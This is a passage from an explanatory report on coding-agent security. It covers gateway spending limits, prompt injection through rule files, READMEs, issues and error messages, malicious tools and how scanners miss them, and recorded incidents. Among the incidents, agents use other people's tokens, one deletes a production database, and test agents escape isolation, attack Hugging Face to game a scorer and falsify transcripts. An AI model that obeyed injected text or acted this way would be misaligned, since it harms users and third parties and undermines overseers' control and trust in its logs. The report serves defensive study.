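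A few agents can use up a large quota. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median request has about 120,000 input tokens, and an average step, including tool time, lasts 28 seconds, so one busy agent sends around 250,000 tokens a minute. If the company's account allows 2 million a minute and the provider counts cached tokens, eight agents use the whole quota. A developer who starts ten at once could then make the company's customer-support chatbot fail, because the provider would reject its requests with error 429 (too many requests). Agents that retry immediately after an error keep the quota used up.

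The company can't fix this by dividing the quota equally. With 200 developers, each would get 10,000 tokens a minute, which isn't enough for one request. The developers' individual limits have to add up to more than the account's quota, which relies on people not all working at once. A production service is probably safest on its own billing account, where it will also keep running if somebody steals a developer's key and uses up the quota on the developers' account.

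### Limits, and how far a budget overshoots

Gateways offer several kinds of limit, and each fails in a different way. A *request limit* caps the number of requests per minute, but 60 requests might contain 1.2 million tokens early in a task and 7 million late in it. A *token limit* follows cost more closely, although a loop that stays just under it can run for weeks. A *concurrency limit* caps how many requests one key can have open at once, so it restrains a developer running ten agents but not one agent in an endless loop. A *budget* is the only one of these limits that caps total spending for the month.

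Administrators have to set these limits and check that they apply. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, offers all of them and can also cap what an agent does in one session. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, a new key has no budget by default, and a key that belongs to a team ignores its owner's personal budget. If the gateway runs without a database, it does not enforce the overall budget and gives only one warning, at startup.

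Even a working budget stops spending late, because the gateway or provider has to learn what each request cost. The overshoot is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay in recording it. The thief in the Gemini case spent about $1,715 an hour, or $29 a minute. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* states that its spending caps take about ten minutes to act and that the customer pays for usage in the meantime, which at the thief's rate would be $290. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* describes a different stolen key, whose owner waited ten hours for billing data to appear. At $29 a minute, a budget that depended on such data would have overshot by about $17,000. LiteLLM normally writes spending to its database every 10 seconds and can take about 20 seconds to share it between copies of the gateway, which would reduce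 the overshoot to around $10 at the same rate.

The delay also includes the time a response takes to finish, because its cost is unknown until then. Requests that run in parallel can all pass the check before the cost of any of them is recorded. Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) reviews public bug reports about LiteLLM. In one report, five simultaneous requests used 663 tokens against a limit of 100 because each had read the counter at zero. In another, a user with a $50 budget spent $764.78. The reports date from March 2026 or earlier, and later versions may behave better.

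A gateway can avoid most of this overspending by reserving money for each request before forwarding it. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* describes a gateway that reserves an estimated cost, ten cents by default, and corrects it when the response is complete. Ten cents is close to the average of $0.11 per step that Zhu and colleagues found. But one step in a hundred cost $0.72 or more, so a burst of expensive requests could still exceed the budget slightly. Google Cloud recommends the simpler precaution of setting the budget slightly below the real limit.

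This makes the fifth premise, that the verdict comes in time, easier to satisfy for spending. Enforcing a budget ten minutes late loses only the money spent in that time, whereas detecting a destructive command that late is a complete failure.

### Whether unusual spending is a good sign of compromise

Unit 42 advises companies to set alerts for spending that departs sharply from a baseline. Such an alert would have caught the Gemini thief, who spent about 455 times the team's monthly bill in two days. But a theft that large is easy to detect, and a fixed spending cap would have stopped it.

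A thief who uses little each day is much harder to catch. Suppose someone copies Maya's gateway key and uses $10 worth of model time a day, about the cost of one average session. Her own spending varies by more than that. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 500 programming tasks four times each. On average, the most expensive run of a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others. No sensible threshold on Maya's daily total would distinguish the thief's $10 from this normal variation. A reseller with 100 such keys could sell $1,000 of model use a day.

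Suppose instead that there is no thief, and Maya spends an afternoon moving a large codebase to a new framework. She runs 20 agents, each making 200 requests. By the formula, each agent sends 43.8 million input tokens, which cost about $24 with perfect caching, so the afternoon costs $480. If she normally spends $10 a day, that is 48 times her baseline, and the alert fires. Pike observes in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that cloud agents make it easy to do a lot of work at once, so days like this are likely to become more common. If each of 200 developers has one every 40 working days, the security team gets five false alarms a day.

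So the claim holds mainly for thieves who spend heavily. A loop, a malicious tool, a stolen key and a busy afternoon can all produce the same rise in spending. To tell them apart, someone has to check where the requests came from and what they contained, or ask Maya. The alert is still useful because a company can pause a key after $480 of spending, before it knows the cause. But the company shouldn't treat a normal bill as evidence that nobody else has the key.

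## Instructions hidden in code and project files

An outsider may be able to steer Maya's agent without the key that a thief would need to spend her company's money. The agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, and some of it can change which commands the model asks for. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in material the model reads to make it follow their instructions.

### What counts as prompt injection

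Jailbreaks and prompt injection both use text to change what a model does, but in a jailbreak the user writes the text to get something the model's developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the action can be ordinary. Installing a package or printing an environment variable breaks none of the developer's rules, and it does harm here only because the user never asked for it.

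Malicious code works whether or not a model reads it. A package install script that steals passwords will steal them whether an agent or a developer runs the install command. The Claude Code flaw that sent API keys to an attacker's address did not depend on the model either, since the program acted on a settings file at startup. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rightly lists that flaw among the dangers of opening an untrusted repository, but a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented it.

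Response tampering happens after the provider has produced the response and before the agent acts on it. Prompt injection happens earlier, when text in the request causes the model to write a harmful command. If the response was tampered with instead, an investigator could search the request and find no cause.

Some cases involve both prompt injection and malicious code. For example, an injected instruction can make the agent write a harmful command into the project's source code, which executes when the developer later runs the program. Other cases fit the definition of prompt injection, because the agent follows an outsider's instruction, but are harmless. The OpenHands projects hide the line "AI/LLM agents: Do not edit the HUMAN section" in their template for proposed changes, so that a person, not the contributor's agent, vouches for the testing.

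*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) classifies hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, regardless of who wrote it. By this definition, a lead developer attacked visitors to his project when he hid an instruction in its README telling their models to buy a certain token. An owner who plants a payload to test their own agent is not attacking anyone.

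### Why the model follows it

The model processes each request as one sequence of tokens, which includes the agent maker's instructions, Maya's prompt, the contents of auth.ts and the output of `npm test`. Developers train models to give the first two more weight than text from a file or a tool. This training makes models more likely to prioritize them, but no mechanism enforces that priority. Liu and colleagues attribute the whole problem to this missing boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

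A coding agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in data, as a chatbot summarising a web page perhaps could, because much of its work consists of following such instructions. For example, it follows the installation steps in a project's README and installs the missing package named in an error message.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defenses against malicious advice planted in error messages. When agents received a general warning that tool output might be unsafe, the attacks still worked in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy against whole classes of action, such as reading secrets or changing permissions, cut those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of the legitimate requests that called for similar actions. Developers whose agents failed that often on such requests would presumably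 switch the policy off.

### Where the text gets in

| Entry point | Who can write it | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file | Whoever can get a change into the repository, or the publisher of a shared rule file | From the first request |
| README | The project's maintainers and contributors | When the agent opens it |
| Issue or pull request | On a public project, anyone with an account | When the agent reads it |
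| Dependency | The package's publisher | When the agent opens its files |
| Tool description | Whoever runs the tool server | From the first request |
| Tool output | Whoever controls the service, test or web page | In the request after the call |

Projects use rule files to give the agent standing instructions, such as which test framework to use, so a model that obeys a poisoned rule file is treating it as it should treat a legitimate one. Developers also import rule files from strangers, along with *skills*, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of job. According to Liu and colleagues, the security firm Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from public registries and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with ordinary malware.

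GitHub displays issues (bug reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed changes) as formatted text, which hides any HTML comments in them. An agent normally receives the raw text, including the comments. Maya could read an entire issue and miss a paragraph that her agent reads.

When an agent looks inside a package to find out why something fails, it may read instructions hidden in the package's text. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) includes package manifests, the files that list a project's packages and settings, among the places where an attacker can put an instruction. Attackers can also put instructions in file names. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in the Windsurf editor that let such an instruction enter the prompt.

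Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. The model reads them along with its other input, so a hostile MCP server can influence an agent that never calls its tools.

### One comment in the failing-test task

Suppose an outside contributor has added a test to the test file for auth.ts. In a comment above it, the contributor claims that these tests fail when the sample data is stale, and that anyone fixing them must first run a refresh script from the contributor's server. The reviewer took the comment for setup advice and merged the change. Maya now asks her agent, which is running in autonomous mode, to fix the failing tests.

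The first two requests contain nothing harmful. The third contains the full text of auth.ts and its test file, including the comment. The timing helps the attacker because the model is diagnosing the test failures and the comment contains an explanation for them.

If the model acts on that reason, the third response contains three tool calls instead of two: run the refresh script, edit `auth.ts` and repeat `npm test`. The agent program carries out all three. The script copies the repository token from Maya's laptop to the contributor's server and prints a line saying the sample data is up to date. The fourth request includes that line and the passing test results, and Maya receives a fourth response saying the tests pass.

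They do pass, so she has little reason to look further. The contributor never had her credentials and never touched the laptop. The script ran with her permissions because the agent has them. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

If Maya had been approving each call, she would have seen the command before it ran and might have questioned the address. But an injection can also disable the approval step. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack on GitHub Copilot in which text in an issue or code comment led the agent to edit its own settings file, after which it ran commands without asking. Microsoft patched this in August 2025.

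### Experiments on four of the entry points

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu et al., 2025) presents AIShellJack, a test framework that puts a malicious instruction into a rule file, gives a coding assistant an ordinary task, and records which commands the assistant executes. The framework has 314 such instructions, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In tests of Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five real codebases, attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these rates are dated.

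One of their observations is probably less dated. When an instruction asked for cloud credentials, the assistant began by searching the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory because the full search was inefficient. An ordinary malicious script fails if the files aren't where its author expected. Here the attacker didn't need to know where the files were, because the model could look for them. A more capable model that follows the instruction will presumably find them faster.

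Tool descriptions are harder to exploit, because the developer's request and every other tool also influence what the agent does. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for wording that works. One model wrote a tool description, a simulated agent with that tool installed answered several user requests, and a judge model scored how close the agent came to running the attacker's command. The first model then used the failures to revise the description, for up to 20 rounds. Descriptions refined on eight requests succeeded in 87% of test cases, averaged over five simulated agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.

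The average success rate against the real products was about 50%. When Xie and colleagues ran the simulated agents on GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same descriptions, the average fell to 26%. The rate for the simulated Copilot fell from 85% to almost zero, so a description tuned to one model may be useless against another. The tests used requests from general chatbot logs and counted only the agent's first response, so they don't show how well the method works on an agent halfway through a job.

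The attack also relied on knowing the agent's built-in instructions. With two practice requests, it succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker had those instructions and 20% of the time without them. But with related versions of the instructions, which anyone could find online, the success rate was 71%. Keeping the instructions secret is therefore a poor defence, at least for popular agents.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 READMEs from real projects in five programming languages and inserted an instruction to send out a private file. An agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 then had to set up each project from its README. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, which happened in up to 85% of trials. Direct commands worked better than polite suggestions, which the agent tended to treat as optional. Moving the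 instruction into a linked page raised the success rate, but the rate fell once the agent had to follow more than two links.

Kao and colleagues then gave 15 people three of these READMEs each and asked for comments on clarity. Nobody identified the injected instruction. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader didn't comment on the injected text at all. In 18, the reader complained only about grammar or phrasing, and in the other three, the reader vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate. The readers were mostly students, and the researchers deliberately hadn't asked them to look for security problems. A security reviewer would probably do better, but most people who merge a documentation change read it as these 15 did, without looking for security problems.

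In the same work, the model behind an agent called OpenDevin was completely fooled. The agent found the private file and issued the correct command to send it, but its container blocked outgoing traffic, so no data left.

Fu and colleagues' attack is the closest to the auth.ts task. The attacker controls something the agent has to interact with, such as a back-end service or a test harness, and puts malicious advice in the error it returns. Fu and colleagues built the same small to-do application in four languages and tested ten attacks on five models, running each combination 15 times, for 3,000 trials. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of them, or 94.8%. The models were small or fairly old (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508), and the basic research agent that ran them had none of the protections of a commercial product.

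The rates were lower for the commercial agents, at 61.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some attacks failed every time, including one that asked the agent to loosen a file's permissions, but that failure depended partly on the wording. When Fu and colleagues replaced the explicit command with vaguer language about repairing the project, the attack succeeded in 46.7% of trials on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code.

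Their most useful experiment kept the malicious text identical to the byte and changed only where the model met it:

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| The error returned by its own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The first row seems inconsistent with Kao and colleagues' 85%, since a README is also a static file. But the models and wording differ, and so does the role of the file. An agent installing a project has to follow the README, while an agent fixing a test only consults a document. Models seem most likely to obey text that looks like the next step of their task. If so, a success rate measured at one entry point is a poor guide to the others, and a company may have more reason to distrust the output of its own test suite than documentation written by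 outsiders.

### Hidden text on GitHub

These experiments show what happens once someone has planted instructions. Nakibly and Babo studied how often people plant them. Their census, completed in November 2026, covers 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from the preceding summer. They searched for text that agents receive but GitHub hides from people, had two models sort it, and removed whatever came from the projects' own templates. They checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand and found 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI.

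Two thirds of these instructions (1,519) coordinated a project's own agents, typically by claiming an issue for one agent so that the others skip it. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, for example through requests for reviews in Japanese, and 345 were restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Coordinating instructions became five times as common among new issues and pull requests between June and September.

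Harmless markers can look alarming. For example, one project's own automation posts hidden messages that begin "[AUTOMATED INSTRUCTION - MUST EXECUTE]". The models labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but a manual check found that only 32 were real. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that an observer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, because the models had the full hidden text and 97% of their alarms were still false.

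More than half of the 43 attacks addressed an agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts incoming issues, and 19 targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The most common goal was to steal secrets. In July 2026, someone opened an issue in the repository of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. It looked like a routine bug report about special characters in API keys, but in a hidden comment the attacker addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by role, claimed that it was in maintenance mode, and told it to use its shell tool to copy the workflow's access token to where a later step could leak it. The attacker had disguised the token as part of the agent's normal output and had clearly read the workflow first.

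That is a documented attack on a real project, but it may well have failed, because Nakibly and Babo counted attempts and did not test any live system. Security researchers hoping for a reward probably made some of the attempts. The count is a lower bound because it excludes visible instructions and anything in source code or rule files. Removal is slow. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact.

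To test whether the attacks could work, five models received all 43, along with imitation tools that recorded each call without executing it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and gpt-5.6-terra carried out none of the attacks. The small, fast gpt-5.6-luna carried out eight, fully or partly.

The zero success rates are encouraging, but they don't rule out successful attacks. Even if the 43 trials had been independent, attacks that succeed 6.7% of the time would all fail about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker than that because 11 of the attacks were copies of a single bait issue. Opus 5.5 also returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases. An attacker who can't take over a triage agent may still be able to stop it from processing an issue.

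### Low rates over many attempts

Developers now publish their own figures for resistance to prompt injection, which have improved quickly. Anthropic included prompt injection in its safety tests of Claude Opus 5. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For coding, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Attackers in that test could adapt their text and had 200 attempts at each scenario.

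A low rate matters less when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 169 attempts and a 56% chance after 200. At 2.09%, an even chance takes 33 attempts. If a public project's triage agent reads every issue, an attacker could make 169 attempts with little effort by opening that many issues, although a maintainer might notice.

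Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as older results show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan's strongest attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

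One would expect this gap if some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 9.4% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is still 4.7%, but even a hundred attempts per scenario can't succeed in more than half of the scenarios. The error can also go the other way, since an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

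A different kind of dependence arises when one poisoned README reaches all 200 of a company's developers. Their agents use the same model and read the same text, so they will tend to fail or resist together. If each agent has a 0.41% chance of being hijacked, the company should expect 0.82 hijacked agents on average, with or without this dependence. But the dependence means that the README will usually hijack none of the agents and occasionally hijack a great many at once.

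The setting matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The later Opus 4.8 did worse on coding, at 2.09% compared with zero for Opus 4.6. The tests had most likely become harder, so these numbers don't form a single trend.

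The number of attempts a company should expect depends on whether attackers are targeting it. If its agents read 10,000 randomly chosen GitHub items a day, the census rate implies about one hidden attack every 11 months, which a current model would very probably resist. A company that runs a triage agent on a popular public repository can't rely on that estimate, because attackers choose how many attempts to make.

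### What a gateway changes

A gateway does not make the model less susceptible to hidden instructions, because it passes the same comment to the same model and relays the resulting tool call. It can increase the risk if the company uses it to move routine work to cheaper models. Triage agents run on every new issue, so a small, fast model is the natural choice for them, but the only model that the attacks succeeded against in Nakibly and Babo's replay was of that kind. The list of models that a gateway key permits therefore affects security as well as cost.

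Budgets help against injections that make an agent use too many tokens. In one of Fu and colleagues' ten attacks, an error message told the agent to keep rebuilding and retesting. After 100 rounds, the agents had used between 2.7 million and 45 million tokens on a task that normally took fewer than 10,000. A spending limit would cut that attack short, but it would not have stopped the other nine, which needed only a command or two.

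Injected text is visible at the gateway. It has to be in the model's context to have any effect, and at a company that sends all its traffic through the gateway, everything an outsider adds to that context passes through it. The hidden comment that Maya couldn't see on GitHub is readable in the request, so an injection filter can examine it. Once a poisoned package or issue becomes public, the security team can also search the log for its wording to learn which agents read it and what they tried to run next, provided the log holds the text of requests and responses and not just metadata.

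This works only for agents that use the gateway. Most of the attacks in the census were aimed at agents that sort issues, review changes or run tests, and such agents normally run on a build server. If a company routes every laptop through its gateway but leaves a provider key in the build system for the triage bot, it has no record of the agent that outsiders are most likely to attack.

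## Misuse of tools, with and without an attacker

Tool misuse is a tool call that an agent can technically make but its user did not authorise. It may involve an attacker, like the contributor who planted a comment in Maya's test file to get her agent to run a harmful script, but an agent can do just as much damage without one. Users authorise many calls without naming them. For example, Maya never mentioned `npm test`, but anyone who asks an agent to fix failing tests expects it to run them.

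### Four causes and some hard cases

A *confused deputy* follows an outsider's instruction, as Maya's agent did. A *malicious tool* does something its description doesn't mention, so the agent makes a reasonable call and the tool's code does the harm. In an *honest mistake*, the agent gets a fact wrong, such as which of two databases is live. In *overreach*, the agent goes beyond its task on its own initiative.

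A mistake and an overreach can produce the same command. The call is a mistake if the user would have authorised it had the facts been as the agent believed, and an overreach if the user would not have. If Maya asks her agent to clear the test database and it clears the live one because a settings file has the labels swapped, the agent has made a mistake. If she had asked only for a bug fix, clearing either database would be overreach, even with the labels right.

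A harder case is an agent that finishes the assigned job with somebody else's access. Maya asks an agent to publish a new version of a package. Her own token lacks the permission, so the agent uses her colleague Tom's token, which it finds in a shared folder. Maya gets the result she wanted, but she never authorised this way of getting it, and Tom's access wasn't hers to lend. If the token had instead been in the project's release settings with no name on it, the agent could reasonably have taken it for the project's own, and using it would be a mistake. If the server had refused Maya's token and the agent then went looking for another, that would be overreach. If Maya had told the agent to use any token it could find, she would be responsible for the misuse.

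The definition is harder to apply when an agent deletes a failing test to make the test suite pass. Maya allowed the agent to edit the project's files, but she clearly didn't want this edit. If every edit she dislikes counts as misuse, the term stops being useful for security, so deleting the test is probably better classed as poor work.

### The confused deputy

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's FORTRAN compiler was in a directory called SYSX and kept usage statistics there, so it had permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging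 output.

The operating system worked as designed when it let the compiler open the file, because the compiler had permission to write to it. But the compiler had that permission so it could write statistics, and it was now using it on a file that a user had chosen. GNU's *Confused deputy* traces the problem to the separation of designation (naming the file) from authorization (having permission to use it).

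In the auth.ts attack, the contributor's comment specified the script, and Maya's account supplied the permission. A server can check that a credential is genuine and covers the request, but the credential doesn't show who wanted the request made or why.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference to an object that also carries the permission to use it. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* describes a version where a separate launcher with few permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. If the launcher has no access to the billing file, it can't pass that file to the compiler.

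Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents as well. They help, but less than with compilers. A compiler handles the statistics file and the debugging file in different lines of code, so a programmer can attach a separate permission to each. A model has no such separation, and the tool call it writes doesn't record whether Maya's request or the stranger's comment prompted it. A company can still reduce the agent's total authority, for example by giving it a token that works on only one repository. An injected instruction can still misuse that token, but the damage is limited to that repository.

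### Malicious tools

A tool that runs on the developer's machine can normally read whatever the agent can, including files that hold credentials. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how cheaply an attacker could produce malicious tools and how well existing scanners would catch them.

Hu and colleagues listed 13 harmful behaviours, such as sending files to an outside server, deleting database records, encrypting files and tying up the processor. A coding model wrote tools for each behaviour, and a checking program ran each tool in a closed environment to see whether it did the intended harm. The checker also rejected tools whose structure was too close to earlier ones, since a scanner that recognised one copy would recognise them all. The model kept trying until a tool passed. This produced 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. The researchers then hid this code inside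 5,727 real tools from public directories. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and every one did both its advertised job and the intended harm.

Safety training didn't prevent any of this. With GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, a working malicious tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 cents on average.

They then ran six scanners on the malicious tools and on 1,147 repositories of harmless ones. VirusTotal pools the results of many antivirus products. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns, and the other three use language models to examine agent tools. The first two columns of figures are averages over the 13 behaviours.

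| Scanner | Malicious tools flagged | Real tools with hidden malicious code flagged | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

To get the 92% in the last row, a company would have to run all six scanners and investigate two out of three harmless repositories. Tencent's and AntGroup's scanners flagged tools with hidden malicious code about as often as they flagged harmless repositories, so their alarms were weak evidence that a tool was malicious. The comparison is rough because one rate counts tools and the other counts whole repositories. Bandit did better on hidden code, but partly because it flags a lot of ordinary code, and the altered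 tools consist mostly of ordinary code.

Cisco's scanner is the most useful of the six for a company worried about theft. It caught 93% to 99% of the standalone tools in the four categories that contact an outside server, with hardly any false alarms. When the same code was hidden in real tools, it caught 48% to 86%. It missed nearly all the standalone tools that damage or block things locally. Nobody had tuned these tools to evade the scanners, so a patient attacker would presumably get more of them through.

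A model gateway is less able to check a tool than any of the scanners, because the tool's code normally doesn't pass through it. When a model calls a date-formatting tool, for example, the gateway receives the call in the model's response and a correctly formatted date in the next request.

### Mistakes and a deleted production database

Some agents destroy data while doing what somebody asked. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that Claude Code deleted a live system and its backups while moving a website to a new server. It had run destructive commands in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. In another case, an agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled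 Windows junctions*).

The best-documented deletion happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the hosting company, Railway, has published its own account. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the API token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to delete the volume, which held the production database, in a single call that took nine seconds.

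The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment histories and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. He adds that the API honoured the request as it would have honoured one from a deployment script. Nothing in the request showed that it came from an agent acting on a guess, which is Hardy's problem again, though no outsider was involved.

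When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, since a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account. If the explanation is right, the agent was mistaken about which environment the volume belonged to, and that mistake made the deletion more damaging. But the deletion happened because the agent overreached. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and PocketOS would hardly have authorised a search for spare tokens even if the volume had been a staging one.

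An observer at the gateway could have read the command, because the model had to write it out. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so the observer would not have known that customers depended on the volume the agent was deleting. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that an observer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

### Overreach at scale

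In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, some of the models attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examines the agents' conduct. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

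The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' reasoning. On either account, harming Hugging Face was not itself their aim. This was overreach rather than a mistake, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

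Impossible tasks seem to have been the trigger. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about its own systems. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were probably responsible until that day, nine days after the attack began. There had been earlier signs on 27 June, when responders traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and advised that nobody needed to stop it.

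OpenAI ran both the models and the machines, so it had fuller records than a customer's gateway would. But its monitoring of agents' reasoning mostly covered internal coding work, not research. The delay is good evidence for the fifth premise, that records are no use unless something checks them in time. It is little evidence of how well a monitor would have done if one had been running.

Agents also falsified some of the records. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and Wijk and colleagues found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. All of the false entries were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts unless OpenAI means a separate set of logs. A gateway has no separate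 set, because it depends on the agent program to report what each command returned.

For their independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, looked almost only at the week of the attack, and had AI agents they call "often-unreliable" do much of the reading. They did not check OpenAI's report.

#### How the test differed from office use

The share of agents that joined the attack does not indicate how often Maya's agent will do something similar, because these agents worked under conditions that few office agents face. Their assigned job was hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. In preliminary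 experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that Codex's normal program and instructions could cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its level in the test. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but the direction is believable.

An earlier episode is closer to office work, where spreadsheets often have dead links. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive, which was impossible because it had no internet access. After reasoning about this for a long time, it tried to break into an internal server to get online, and failed. Five days later, another agent that couldn't find a file it needed used a stranger's Hugging Face token that it had found exposed on the internet, much as Maya's agent used Tom's token.

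### Remedies that act where tools run

A company can limit misuse where the tool call takes effect. These limits work whether or not the call is visible to a gateway, and most work without anyone knowing what caused the misuse.

*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the access its task needs. A domain-only token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Knowing what access a credential gives is difficult, though. PocketOS never intended its token to give access to the database. A company can check a token by using it on a disposable test account to try an action it should not allow.

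*Sandboxing* means running the agent in a closed environment, such as a container, with limited access to files and the network. It keeps the agent away from tokens left on a laptop. It also stopped the data theft in Kao and colleagues' OpenDevin test, even though the model had been completely fooled. OpenAI's agents were sandboxed too, but they got out through flaws in a shared server that the sandboxes could reach to install software packages. Many companies' build containers can reach a similar server. OpenAI now advises that no single control "should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and is adding a second, independent layer of network restrictions.

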